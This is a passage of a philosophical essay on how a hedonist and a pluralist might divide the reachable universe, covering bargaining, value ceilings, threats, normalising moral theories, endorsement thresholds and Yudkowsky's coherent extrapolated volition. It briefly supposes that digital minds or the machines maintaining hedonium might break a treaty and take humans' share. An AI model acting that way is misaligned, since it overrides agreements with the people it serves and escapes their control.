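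On Ruth's values, Häggström is right, because the preserve gives up a galaxy's worth of bliss, and that loss is the same size however many other galaxies there are. But she still has a reason to accept the preserve if Daniel's side might otherwise stop her. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, giving up one is worthwhile for her if it raises her chance of getting the rest by more than about one in 20 billion.

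### How a split scores

Suppose Daniel's side gets g galaxies and Ruth turns the others into hedonium. Ruth has a linear view, so if we ignore the little pleasure that Daniel's galaxies contain,

Ruth's score = 1 − g / 20 billion.

Daniel's score depends on how quickly extra galaxies stop mattering to him. On a bounded view, total value approaches a ceiling however many resources a civilization uses. If his ceiling is low, his score might be

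Daniel's score = g / (g + 0.1),

which gets him halfway to the ceiling with a tenth of a galaxy. If he has a linear view instead, his score is g / 20 billion.

| Daniel's galaxies | Ruth | Daniel with a low ceiling | Daniel with a linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 | 0.91 | almost 0 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.99 | almost 0 |
| 2 billion | 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

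If Daniel's view has a low ceiling, ten galaxies give him nearly everything he wants, and Ruth loses one part in two billion. If both have linear views, their scores always add up to 1, so an even split gives each a score of one half.

Daniel's ceiling could be much higher than this and still allow a deal. Suppose he needs 250 million galaxies to get halfway to it. If he gets 2 billion galaxies and Ruth gets the other 18 billion, each gets 0.9 of the value they could get from all 20 billion. If he needs more than 250 million to get halfway, no split gives both of them that much.

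*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compares similar options for dividing resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. If humans keep 0.01 percent, a total utilitarian would rate the result about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because even that share would make them astronomically richer than they are now. Shulman and Bostrom think both sides should find this compromise attractive before they know who will prevail, partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

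### What bargaining can add

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. If Ruth's and Daniel's sides each have an even chance of winning a fight, each can expect a score of 0.5. If Daniel's view has a low ceiling, a treaty that gives him ten galaxies nearly doubles both expected scores. If both views are linear, an even split also gives each side 0.5, but it avoids the damage of fighting and the risk of ending up with nothing.

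Both sides can do better than a simple split if they care about different things, because each can give up what it values less. Forethought gives the example of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, Daniel may care especially about the solar system, while Ruth doesn't mind where her hedonium is. He may also want to help people who are alive today, while she can wait.

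Two people with linear views can also gain if one use of resources serves them both. Forethought calls this a hybrid good and suggests a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If a universe full of these beings scores 0.6 for Ruth and 0.7 for Daniel, both would prefer it to an even split. But if a stripped-down tile yields a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of resources as a wise mind, Ruth scores the hybrid universe at only 0.001 and is better off with half the galaxies. Forethought thinks hybrids are unlikely to help much when each side's best use of resources is very specific.

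Similar values can make a bargain harder. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nobody can worship both deities at once. Ruth and her fellow hedonist Leah could have the same problem, because they disagree about what pleasure is.

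Cooperation can become more valuable as more parties join, even when they all have linear views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who, per unit of resources, value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy, flourishing people, and care very little about simulations of anyone else. If they pool their resources to create flourishing people, there will be a million times as many as each could have created alone. By their own standards, each is then a thousand times better off than if they had spent their resources on simulations of themselves.

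Hedonists who split into a million equal factions could do the same. A faction that makes its own favourite bliss with a millionth of the universe scores 0.000001. If they all agree to make one kind of bliss that each considers a thousandth as good as its favourite, each scores 0.001. Each faction then gains a thousandfold from the agreement but still misses nearly everything it wanted.

### Why a ceiling may not help

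The best case for the preserve depends on Daniel's low ceiling, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such ceilings make people easy to satisfy. They think a ceiling would most naturally apply to the value of the whole universe, including the parts humanity can never reach. Those parts may be vast or even infinite, and may contain a great many alien civilizations.

Suppose flourishing aliens already fill a trillion galaxies elsewhere. Daniel's universe is then very close to its ceiling before he does anything. Each galaxy he adds makes only a tiny difference, but almost the same difference as the one before, just as a short enough piece of a curve looks straight. If the most that humanity could add counts as 1, the earlier formula now gives Daniel about 0.0000000005 for ten galaxies and about 0.505 for half of the 20 billion. He is therefore almost as hard to satisfy in a bargain as someone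 with a linear view.

Daniel could avoid this by putting the ceiling only on the difference humanity makes. He would then care about how things go in humanity's part of the universe, however much value exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that he could then prefer a plan that gives the universe no better chance than the alternative of reaching any level of value, and a worse chance of reaching some. That is a serious problem if he wants the universe to be as good as possible. It may not trouble someone with a narrower concern, such as a woman who wants her grandchildren to flourish, because learning that there may be aliens doesn't usually weaken that kind of desire.

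Wealth could also make Daniel harder to satisfy. Someone may want both a comfortable life, which takes few resources, and as many galaxies as possible. While she is poor, she cares most about the comfortable life, so a small share satisfies her. Once she has it, only the desire for galaxies is left, and it may never level off. Forethought therefore suggests that the same bargaining procedure could satisfy people more easily now than after they become very rich. People might also accept fair terms more readily now, because they don't yet know what they would want after reflection.

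### If hedonium is bad rather than empty

So far, Daniel has scored a galaxy of hedonium as worth nothing. Suppose he comes to see it as slightly bad, perhaps as a kind of desecration, and considers it one ten-billionth as bad as a galaxy of rich civilizations is good. If a galaxy of rich civilizations is worth 1 to him, his ten galaxies are worth 10 and Ruth's nearly 20 billion are worth about −2.

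If Daniel subtracts the bad from the good and then applies his low ceiling, he gets

8 / (8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.99,

and he is as content as before. If he applies the ceiling to the good and the bad separately, he gets

10 / (10 + 0.1) − 2 / (2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04.

Under this method, a dislike of one part in ten billion makes Bostrom's bargain barely better than extinction. Giving Daniel half the universe only raises his score to about 0.09, because the other half still contains 10 billion galaxies of hedonium.

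Daniel could face this problem even if he didn't think bliss was bad. The figures would be the same if one tile in ten billion came out in agony by mistake and he thought a galaxy of agony was as bad as a galaxy of civilizations is good. In an even more extreme example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a single happy solar system gets at least halfway to the ceiling on good. If good and bad have equal ceilings and count separately, one solar system's worth of bad among all the stars humanity could reach is enough to lose more than half the achievable value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) puts the number of those stars at about 10²².

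Subtracting first avoids this but also has odd results. A million galaxies of misery and a million equally intense galaxies of joy cancel out, so together they are worth no more than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would make this a mostly great future. Daniel may find it hard to believe that such a small addition could matter so much.

He may also think there is no limit to how bad a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that a hell ten times as large seems fairly plausibly ten times as bad, although a paradise ten times as large doesn't seem anywhere near ten times as good. But if one happy solar system is close to the best possible future and there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even a 1 in 10²² chance that someone will fill the reachable universe with suffering could outweigh everything good that humanity might achieve. Anyone with this view has a strong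 reason to care who else gets a galaxy and what they might do with it.

### Threats

Suppose a third party doesn't care about pleasure or pain but wants more galaxies. He could threaten to make dolorium unless Ruth gives him some of her galaxies. Forethought points out that this differs from trade, where both people are glad of the exchange. Ruth would rather the man threatening her had never existed, whether or not she gives in.

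Forethought works out the damage if people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats of the worst kind. If good and bad count equally, and the other 99 percent goes to the best possible use, the future is worth

0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

If a given amount of resources can produce a hundred times as much bad as good, it is worth

0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01,

which is worse than extinction. Ruth's guess about which case applies depends partly on Shulman's question of whether pain is as cheap to produce as pleasure. A Daniel who totals good and bad separately could lose most of the value of his preserve even in the first case.

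Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Today's laws forbid some kinds of blackmail, but it isn't clear that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented all value-destroying threats. One difficulty is that the same words can express a threat or an offer. If Daniel thinks hedonium is bad, Ruth could offer to make less of it in return for payment. This is an honest offer if she would have made the hedonium anyway, and extortion if she plans to make it only so that he will pay her to stop. Forethought adds that little public research exists on such threats, partly because spreading knowledge of them can make them more likely.

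### Who gets to divide the universe

Some people reject terms like Bostrom's. They would let hedonists convert their own share of the universe, and would make the rest more blissful where this required little sacrifice. But they want most matter to become art, culture and many kinds of conscious beings, so they refuse to give hedonists 99.9999 percent of it. The remaining millionth would be 20,000 galaxies, far more than Daniel could use if his ceiling were low. People who still refuse must have a higher ceiling or none, or must think hedonists have no right to so large a share.

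Equal shares would give each of the 8 billion people alive today two and a half galaxies. If one person in a million were a hedonist like Ruth, these 8,000 people would own 20,000 galaxies, a millionth of the total, and the hedonists would score 0.000001 before any trade. They might still do well if most other people had low ceilings and wanted to live near home, because they could then trade one nearby galaxy for a great many remote ones. One in a million is roughly the smallest minority for which Forethought considers whether trade could secure a mostly great future.

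Moorhouse and MacAskill note that equal shares with little scope for trade would waste many galaxies on people who have no use for them. If the first to arrive could claim what they found, a few people might end up with nearly everything. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, warns that private actors will decide if nobody makes a plan. He suggests the law might require some portion of space to serve a high-value purpose. Ruth and Daniel could both vote for such a law and still disagree about which purposes are high-value.

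Forethought thinks trade is less likely to produce a very good future if only a few people hold power, because the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. Under majority rule, however, the majority can ban things that a minority values highly. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, for example, though these arguably do little social harm. A majority of low-ceiling pluralists could similarly ban hedonium, even if they had no use for the galaxies it would fill, and Ruth's score would drop from almost 1 to almost 0.

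Humans may also not be entitled to divide the universe among themselves. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that other powers may already have norms for the cosmos, and that it may be arrogant and unwise for humanity to insist that its own prevail. Any agreement would also bind minds that don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom worry that, once digital minds greatly outnumber humans, they might break the bargain and take the humans' small share. They suggest designing most of the new minds to want to uphold it, and compare humans to other minorities whom people protect at great expense, such as the elderly and white rhinos. But they also ask whether it is fair to design someone to consent.

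Although hedonium itself can't break a treaty, the machines that maintain it might if they share Ruth's values, because they would always see Daniel's preserve as a galaxy that could have been hedonium.

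## What the disagreement shows about an endorsement threshold

Ruth and Daniel both began by accepting that a future is good enough if our idealized values would endorse it. Before they can apply this rule to hedonium, they have to agree on four things:

1. Which idealizations are admissible.
2. How each set of idealized values scores a future, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.
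3. A cut-off, which is the lowest acceptable score.
4. What to do when the scores disagree.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it scores at least 0.5 and near-best if it scores at least 0.9. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. It scores 0.001 if it is as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

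Suppose the only admissible idealizations are Ruth's and Daniel's. Ruth scores hedonium at 1 and a rich civilization that fills the same galaxies with friends, scholars and musicians at 0.001. Daniel's scores are the reverse. Ruth would therefore give up a guaranteed civilization for a 1 percent chance of hedonium, even if the other 99 percent were a chance of extinction, and Daniel would accept the same odds to trade hedonium for the civilization. A future with a score this low can still be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a future can be wonderful in absolute terms and still achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible.

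People can also disagree about what counts as zero on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the end of humanity as extinction only if nothing morally valuable replaces it. If the conversion to hedonium kills everyone, Ruth wouldn't call it extinction, because an enormous number of blissful successors would replace humanity. A pluralist who, unlike Daniel, gives bare pleasure no value would call it extinction. A negative utilitarian who thinks an empty universe is at least as good as any other future can't use the scale, because extinction would have to score both 0 and 1.

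### Three ways to combine the scores

If one approval is enough, hedonium passes on Ruth's score and the civilization passes on Daniel's, even with the cut-off at 0.9. Ruth may then build a universe that Daniel thinks almost worthless, and he can't object under the rule.

If every idealization must approve, both futures fail, even at a threshold of 0.5. This rule protects Daniel from hedonium, but it also rejects the future that most people would call good, because one hedonist regrets the bliss its galaxies could have contained. A divided universe might satisfy both Daniel and the hedonist if Daniel's ceiling is low.

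Averaging looks like a reasonable compromise. If Ruth's score has weight w and Daniel's has the rest, then

average score of hedonium = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.001.

With equal weights, both futures average 0.5005, so both barely qualify as mostly great and neither is near-best. If Ruth's weight rises to 0.51, hedonium passes a threshold of 0.5 and the civilization fails. If her weight falls to 0.49, the results reverse. For either future to pass a threshold of 0.9, whoever favors it needs about nine tenths of the weight.

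If idealized values are evidence about a truth that holds for everyone, w is the probability that Ruth is right. If they determine what is good relative to each person, w is the share of influence Ruth gets, and someone has to decide how large a share she deserves.

It is also unclear whether the cut-off applies to the original averages or to rescaled ones. Neither future averages close to 1, because no available future scores 1 with both sides. The two sides could rescale the averages so that the highest becomes 1. With equal weights, hedonium and the civilization would then both score 1 and pass easily. But after rescaling, the best available compromise always passes, however little either side likes it, so they can no longer use the rule to judge whether it is good enough.

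### Lowering the bar

A cut-off of 0.5 may be too demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. All of them are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. On a linear view, this future scores close to 0 if it leaves nearly all the galaxies unused. Anyone who would gladly accept this future has a reason to choose a lower cut-off.

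The obvious lower bar is "better than extinction", which means any score above 0:

| | Better than extinction | At least 0.5 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Everyone must approve | Both pass | Both fail | Both fail |
| Equal average | Both pass | Both just pass | Both fail |

Both futures now pass all three versions, so Ruth and Daniel could agree that either is acceptable. But they would have agreed to very little, because a few thousand people in a bunker, each slightly glad to be alive, would also pass. The rule gives no reason to prefer common-sense utopia to the bunker.

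The low bar also makes the verdict depend on whether someone rates hedonium slightly above or slightly below extinction. Suppose everyone must approve, and Daniel decides that hedonium is faintly distasteful and changes his score from 0.001 to −0.001. At a cut-off of 0.5, this changes nothing, because he was already rejecting hedonium. But if the bar is extinction, hedonium now fails, although his opinion of it has barely changed.

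### Putting two scales together

An equal average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is as large for Ruth as it is for Daniel. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this assumption arbitrary. Ruth's scale records which gambles she would take, and so does Daniel's, but neither contains an exchange rate between them. If one point on Ruth's scale counts for as much as k points on Daniel's, her weight in the average becomes

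wk / (wk + 1 − w).

With equal weights and k = 10, hedonium scores about 0.91 and passes even a threshold of 0.9, while the civilization scores only 0.09. The choice of exchange rate alone can therefore determine whether hedonium passes.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, which gives every theory the same range. Suppose Ruth scores the worst feasible future at −1, while Daniel, who thinks suffering is much worse than joy is good, scores it at −99. Her range is 2 and his is 100, so matching them makes k = 50 and gives her a weight of about 0.98. Daniel would lose almost all his influence over which good future to build because he thinks a universe of agony is so terrible.

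Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give a different objection to matching theories' ranges. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the ranges are matched, lying is as wrong on the absolute view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She must then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban is only a millionth of a percent.

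Moorhouse and MacAskill also object to any method based on the best or worst feasible future, including the simple average that Ruth and Daniel started with. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, the estimated value of the best feasible future grew in proportion. Someone who matched theories by their best feasible futures would have had to cut the linear view's influence on familiar decisions to less than a billionth of its previous level, solely because of this discovery.

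Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to match variances. The variance of a view is the average squared distance between its scores and their mean, so it depends on how the view scores every option, not just the extremes. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, none worse than extinction. Ruth scores one of them at 1 and nine at 0, which gives a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation (its square root) of 0.3. Daniel scores five at 1 and five at 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Matching the two variances makes k = 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.7, and Ruth's weight is about 0.63. For views of this kind, each point on the scale counts for more when the view is harder to satisfy.

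Variance depends on which other outcomes are possible. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst feasible future to the ten makes Daniel's scores far more spread out than Ruth's and raises her weight to about 0.91. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would base the exchange rate on the probabilities that the decision-maker would give to all possible options before seeing any evidence. This is meant to stop the rate from changing with every new decision, but few people know what those probabilities are.

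They have a good reason for not matching the views separately within each decision, as Lockhart does. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and an environmentalist have equal weight and rank three futures as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Hedonium | Civilization | Nature preserve |
| Daniel | Civilization | Nature preserve | Hedonium |
| Environmentalist | Nature preserve | Hedonium | Civilization |

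When only two futures are available, matching within the decision makes the gap between them the same size for everyone, so the future that two of the three people prefer wins. Hedonium beats the civilization, the civilization beats the preserve, and the preserve beats hedonium, so a series of pairwise choices could cycle forever.

Another approach is to look for a case where two views agree about how much is at stake. If Ruth and Daniel agree on how bad agony is, they can treat their worst feasible futures as equally bad. One of Ruth's points is then worth 99 of Daniel's.

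| How they match the scales | Ruth's weight | Hedonium | Civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Range | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Variance, ten futures | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Agreement about pain | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ruth benefits in these examples because Daniel fears the worst more and is easier to please. With other numbers, Daniel would benefit. The result also depends on which case they agree about. Total utilitarians care about the sum of well-being, and average utilitarians care about its average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that if the two theories agree about worlds with one person, the total view will determine the answer to almost every real question about population, whereas the average view will do so if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

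*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that the search for a principled method "in a certain sense" failed. It is also unclear why every view should have an equal say. Ruth and Daniel can complain of unfairness if one of them gets no influence, but nobody can be unfair to a theory such as hedonism. Equal say makes more sense as a way for people to share power than as a way to find out who is right.

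### Choosing the idealizations

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have settled on a cut-off and a version of the rule. If a future needs approval from just one idealization, adding another to the list can only help it, whereas if it needs approval from all of them, adding another can only hurt it. So whoever decides what goes on the list has a great deal of control over the verdict.

The disagreement could arise within Daniel alone. Suppose he has ten possible ways of reflecting, and four of them include the bliss machine and turn him into a hedonist. If one approval is enough, hedonium passes even without Ruth. If he averages over the ten ways, the civilization scores about 0.6. But he could split each of the four routes through the machine into two, according to which of two letters he reads first. That would make eight hedonist Daniels and six pluralist ones, and the civilization's score would fall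 to about 0.43. It would be absurd for a galaxy's future to depend on whether he counts those routes separately.

Daniel might not be able to keep hedonists off the list with a general test, because a hedonist like Ruth can be fully informed, consistent and patient. If he excludes her because she endorses hedonium, the rule permits only what he already approves of.

The list of people matters most for futures like hedonium, which one careful person would choose and another would reject. It makes little difference to the verdict on a universe of paperclips, which hardly anyone would choose however long they reflected. The cut-off and the method of combining scores also matter, since changing them changed the verdicts in the earlier table even though Ruth and Daniel were the only people on the list throughout.

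### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to deal with these choices before anyone knew what they would lead to. He proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. He calls what a person would want under these conditions their extrapolated volition, and uses three rough measures of how far to trust it:

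- Spread is the extent to which the result is unpredictable. Daniel's volition has a large spread if he might end up preferring either bliss or friendship, depending on which he experiences first.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. The woman whose mother has dementia has a muddled volition if she would regret lying to her and would also regret telling her the truth.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

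Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Coherence isn't decided by majority vote. Yudkowsky thinks a weak, muddled preference shared by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent.

He also requires far more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one, and spread, muddle and distance weaken a "yes" more than a "no". In his example, a distant future self has an 80 percent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it.

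Hedonium is a very narrow target, so a humanity divided between Ruths and Daniels wouldn't build it under these rules. It might not build Daniel's civilization across every galaxy either, since the Ruths would strongly object to the waste. But it would have a reason to preserve the means of building both. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about other things. The proposal therefore resembles the version in which everyone must approve, except that the strength of people's objections also matters. Where people's volitions diverge, it leaves their options open instead of ruling them all out.

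If nothing coheres, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want. The programmers may try another reasonable definition of "want", but he would allow only about three tries. If they went through sixteen definitions looking for a result they liked, they would be choosing the result themselves. This limit is a sensible answer to Daniel's temptation to leave Ruth off the list, but it doesn't determine which definitions to try.

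Yudkowsky revised the essay two days after writing it. He no longer wanted the rules about coherence to bind the process from the start, because people who have to compromise about everything may find it almost impossible to agree to stop. He thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. That weakens Daniel's protection against hedonium, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. This would stop hedonium if the judge had Daniel's values, but might not if the judge had Ruth's.

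Extrapolation and coherence are also in tension. A contributor to a discussion called *CEV* argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", and suggests finding what people agree on first and extrapolating only that. Ruth and Daniel already agree about pain relief, visitors and the piano, so their joint volition would be easy to construct. But extrapolating it would raise the question that divides them again, because their agreement leaves open whether they want the visitors for the sake of friendship or for the pleasure they bring.

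### Staying close to present values

Daniel might want to admit only idealizations that stay close to people's current values. Counting how many values two people share can be a badly misleading measure of closeness, even though it is a natural one.

Yudkowsky imagines human values as a sum of 245 components and warns against giving a machine only ten of them. Such a machine might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Leaving out just one component could be enough to ruin the result, even if the values aren't complementary. Suppose that in one future each of the 245 values scores 1, for a total of 245. In another future, 244 of them score 1.01, but liberty scores −1,000. Someone with all 245 values scores the second future at about −754 and rejects it. Someone who shares more than 99 percent of those values, lacking only the concern for liberty, compares 246.44 with 244 and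 chooses it.

Counting the differences between two people can also overstate how much one would object to the future the other would build. A woman might differ from Daniel in her religion, her sense of humour and her taste in nearly everything, and still build a civilization that he would score at 0.95.

He could instead measure closeness by how highly he would score the future that each idealization would choose. Ruth would then be very far away, as he expects. But he would again be using his own verdict to decide who is admissible, so the rule would only restate what he already thinks.

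Yudkowsky's "distance" measures how hard a conclusion is to explain, not how much anyone's values have changed. Ruth could explain her argument for hedonium to Daniel in an afternoon, while conclusions that seem obviously right today might once have taken decades to explain. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. A rule that stayed close to their values would have protected their prejudices.

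Distance is more useful for judging how much to trust the person doing the extrapolating. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who wants to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. This gives Ruth a reason not to overrule Daniel by appealing to what his wiser self would want, but it doesn't show that his wiser self would be wrong.

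### Approving every step

A series of small changes may seem safer than one large change. Daniel could choose an improvement that nearly anyone would accept, such as getting enough sleep, and let his slightly wiser self choose the next one. If each self endorses the next, it may seem that Daniel must endorse the last.

This doesn't follow. Let a number from 0 to 1 measure how much Daniel cares about anything besides pleasure. He starts at 1, and each step lowers the number by 0.01. Suppose each self scores the future that another self would choose at 1 minus the difference between their two numbers.

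| Steps taken | Previous self's score | Original Daniel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

Each version of Daniel considers the next version's choice near-best, but after a hundred steps he would choose hedonium, which the original Daniel would score at 0.

Changes in random directions would be less dangerous, because many of them would cancel out. With steps of the same size, Daniel would typically be about 0.1 from where he started after a hundred steps, and he would need roughly ten thousand to move a distance of 1. But a machine that rewards him a little for valuing bliss would push him the same way every time, and even without such a push, a million years is long enough for a great many steps.

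Daniel's original self could have a veto. In the example, with a threshold of 0.9, he would stop the process soon after the tenth step, whether the steps were corrupting him or correcting a mistake. If hedonism is true, his low score for the final result is part of the error that reflection removed. Yudkowsky raises the same worry when he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future.

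A compromise would be to keep a copy of the original Daniel, explain each change to the copy, and let him object at any time. This would catch any change that nobody could justify to him. It would work less well if the explanations gradually changed the copy too, or if he could no longer understand them. Small steps are most useful early on, when they remove tiredness, ignorance and fear. After that, most of the remaining questions are of the kind Daniel and Ruth disagree about, and taking smaller steps doesn't answer them.

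### What a threshold can still do

An endorsement threshold can be useful without ranking hedonium against a rich civilization. Ruth and Daniel both reject universes of paperclips, of dolorium, and of failed hedonium that feels nothing. These futures fail even the most permissive version of the rule, in which one approval is enough, and establishing this doesn't require putting Ruth's and Daniel's values on a common scale.

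This achieves a lot if the greatest dangers are futures that almost nobody wants, which accidents and unchecked competition could produce without anyone's endorsement. Ruth and Daniel could cooperate to prevent them for centuries before their disagreement mattered. The list of idealizations must still leave out anyone who would approve of paperclips, but that is much easier to defend than leaving out Ruth.

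Their disagreement can also be a reason to put off choices that nobody could reverse. Suppose they think each of them is equally likely to be right, and that waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth of the value of whatever they built. If they fill the universe with either future now, its expected score is 0.5005. If they wait and have a chance q of finding out who is right, the expected score is

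0.999999 × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5005].

This is higher if q is above about one in a million. The calculation assumes that one of them is right, that they would act on what they learned, and that nobody else takes the galaxies while they think. But even a small chance of finding an answer is enough to justify a delay that loses so little.

People who can't postpone every decision could still prefer options that leave the others available. Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to support starting from humanity's combined wishes instead of acting on each person's wishes separately. He argues that a collective process could later let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could not rewrite the rules for everyone. By the same reasoning, hedonium looks like the wrong place to start, because nothing in a universe filled with it could reverse the choice. A rich civilization could change course,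 but its inhabitants would have a strong claim not to become hedonium, so settling a galaxy closes off more options than leaving it empty.

Waiting also has risks. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could become so anxious to avoid moral error that it turned overbearing and paranoid, and lost the openness it needed to make progress. A long delay could also favor one side. If a few solar systems of flourishing people are enough for Daniel, he could wait forever and lose almost nothing, but Ruth would lose nearly everything she cares about, so she has good reason to ask for a deadline.
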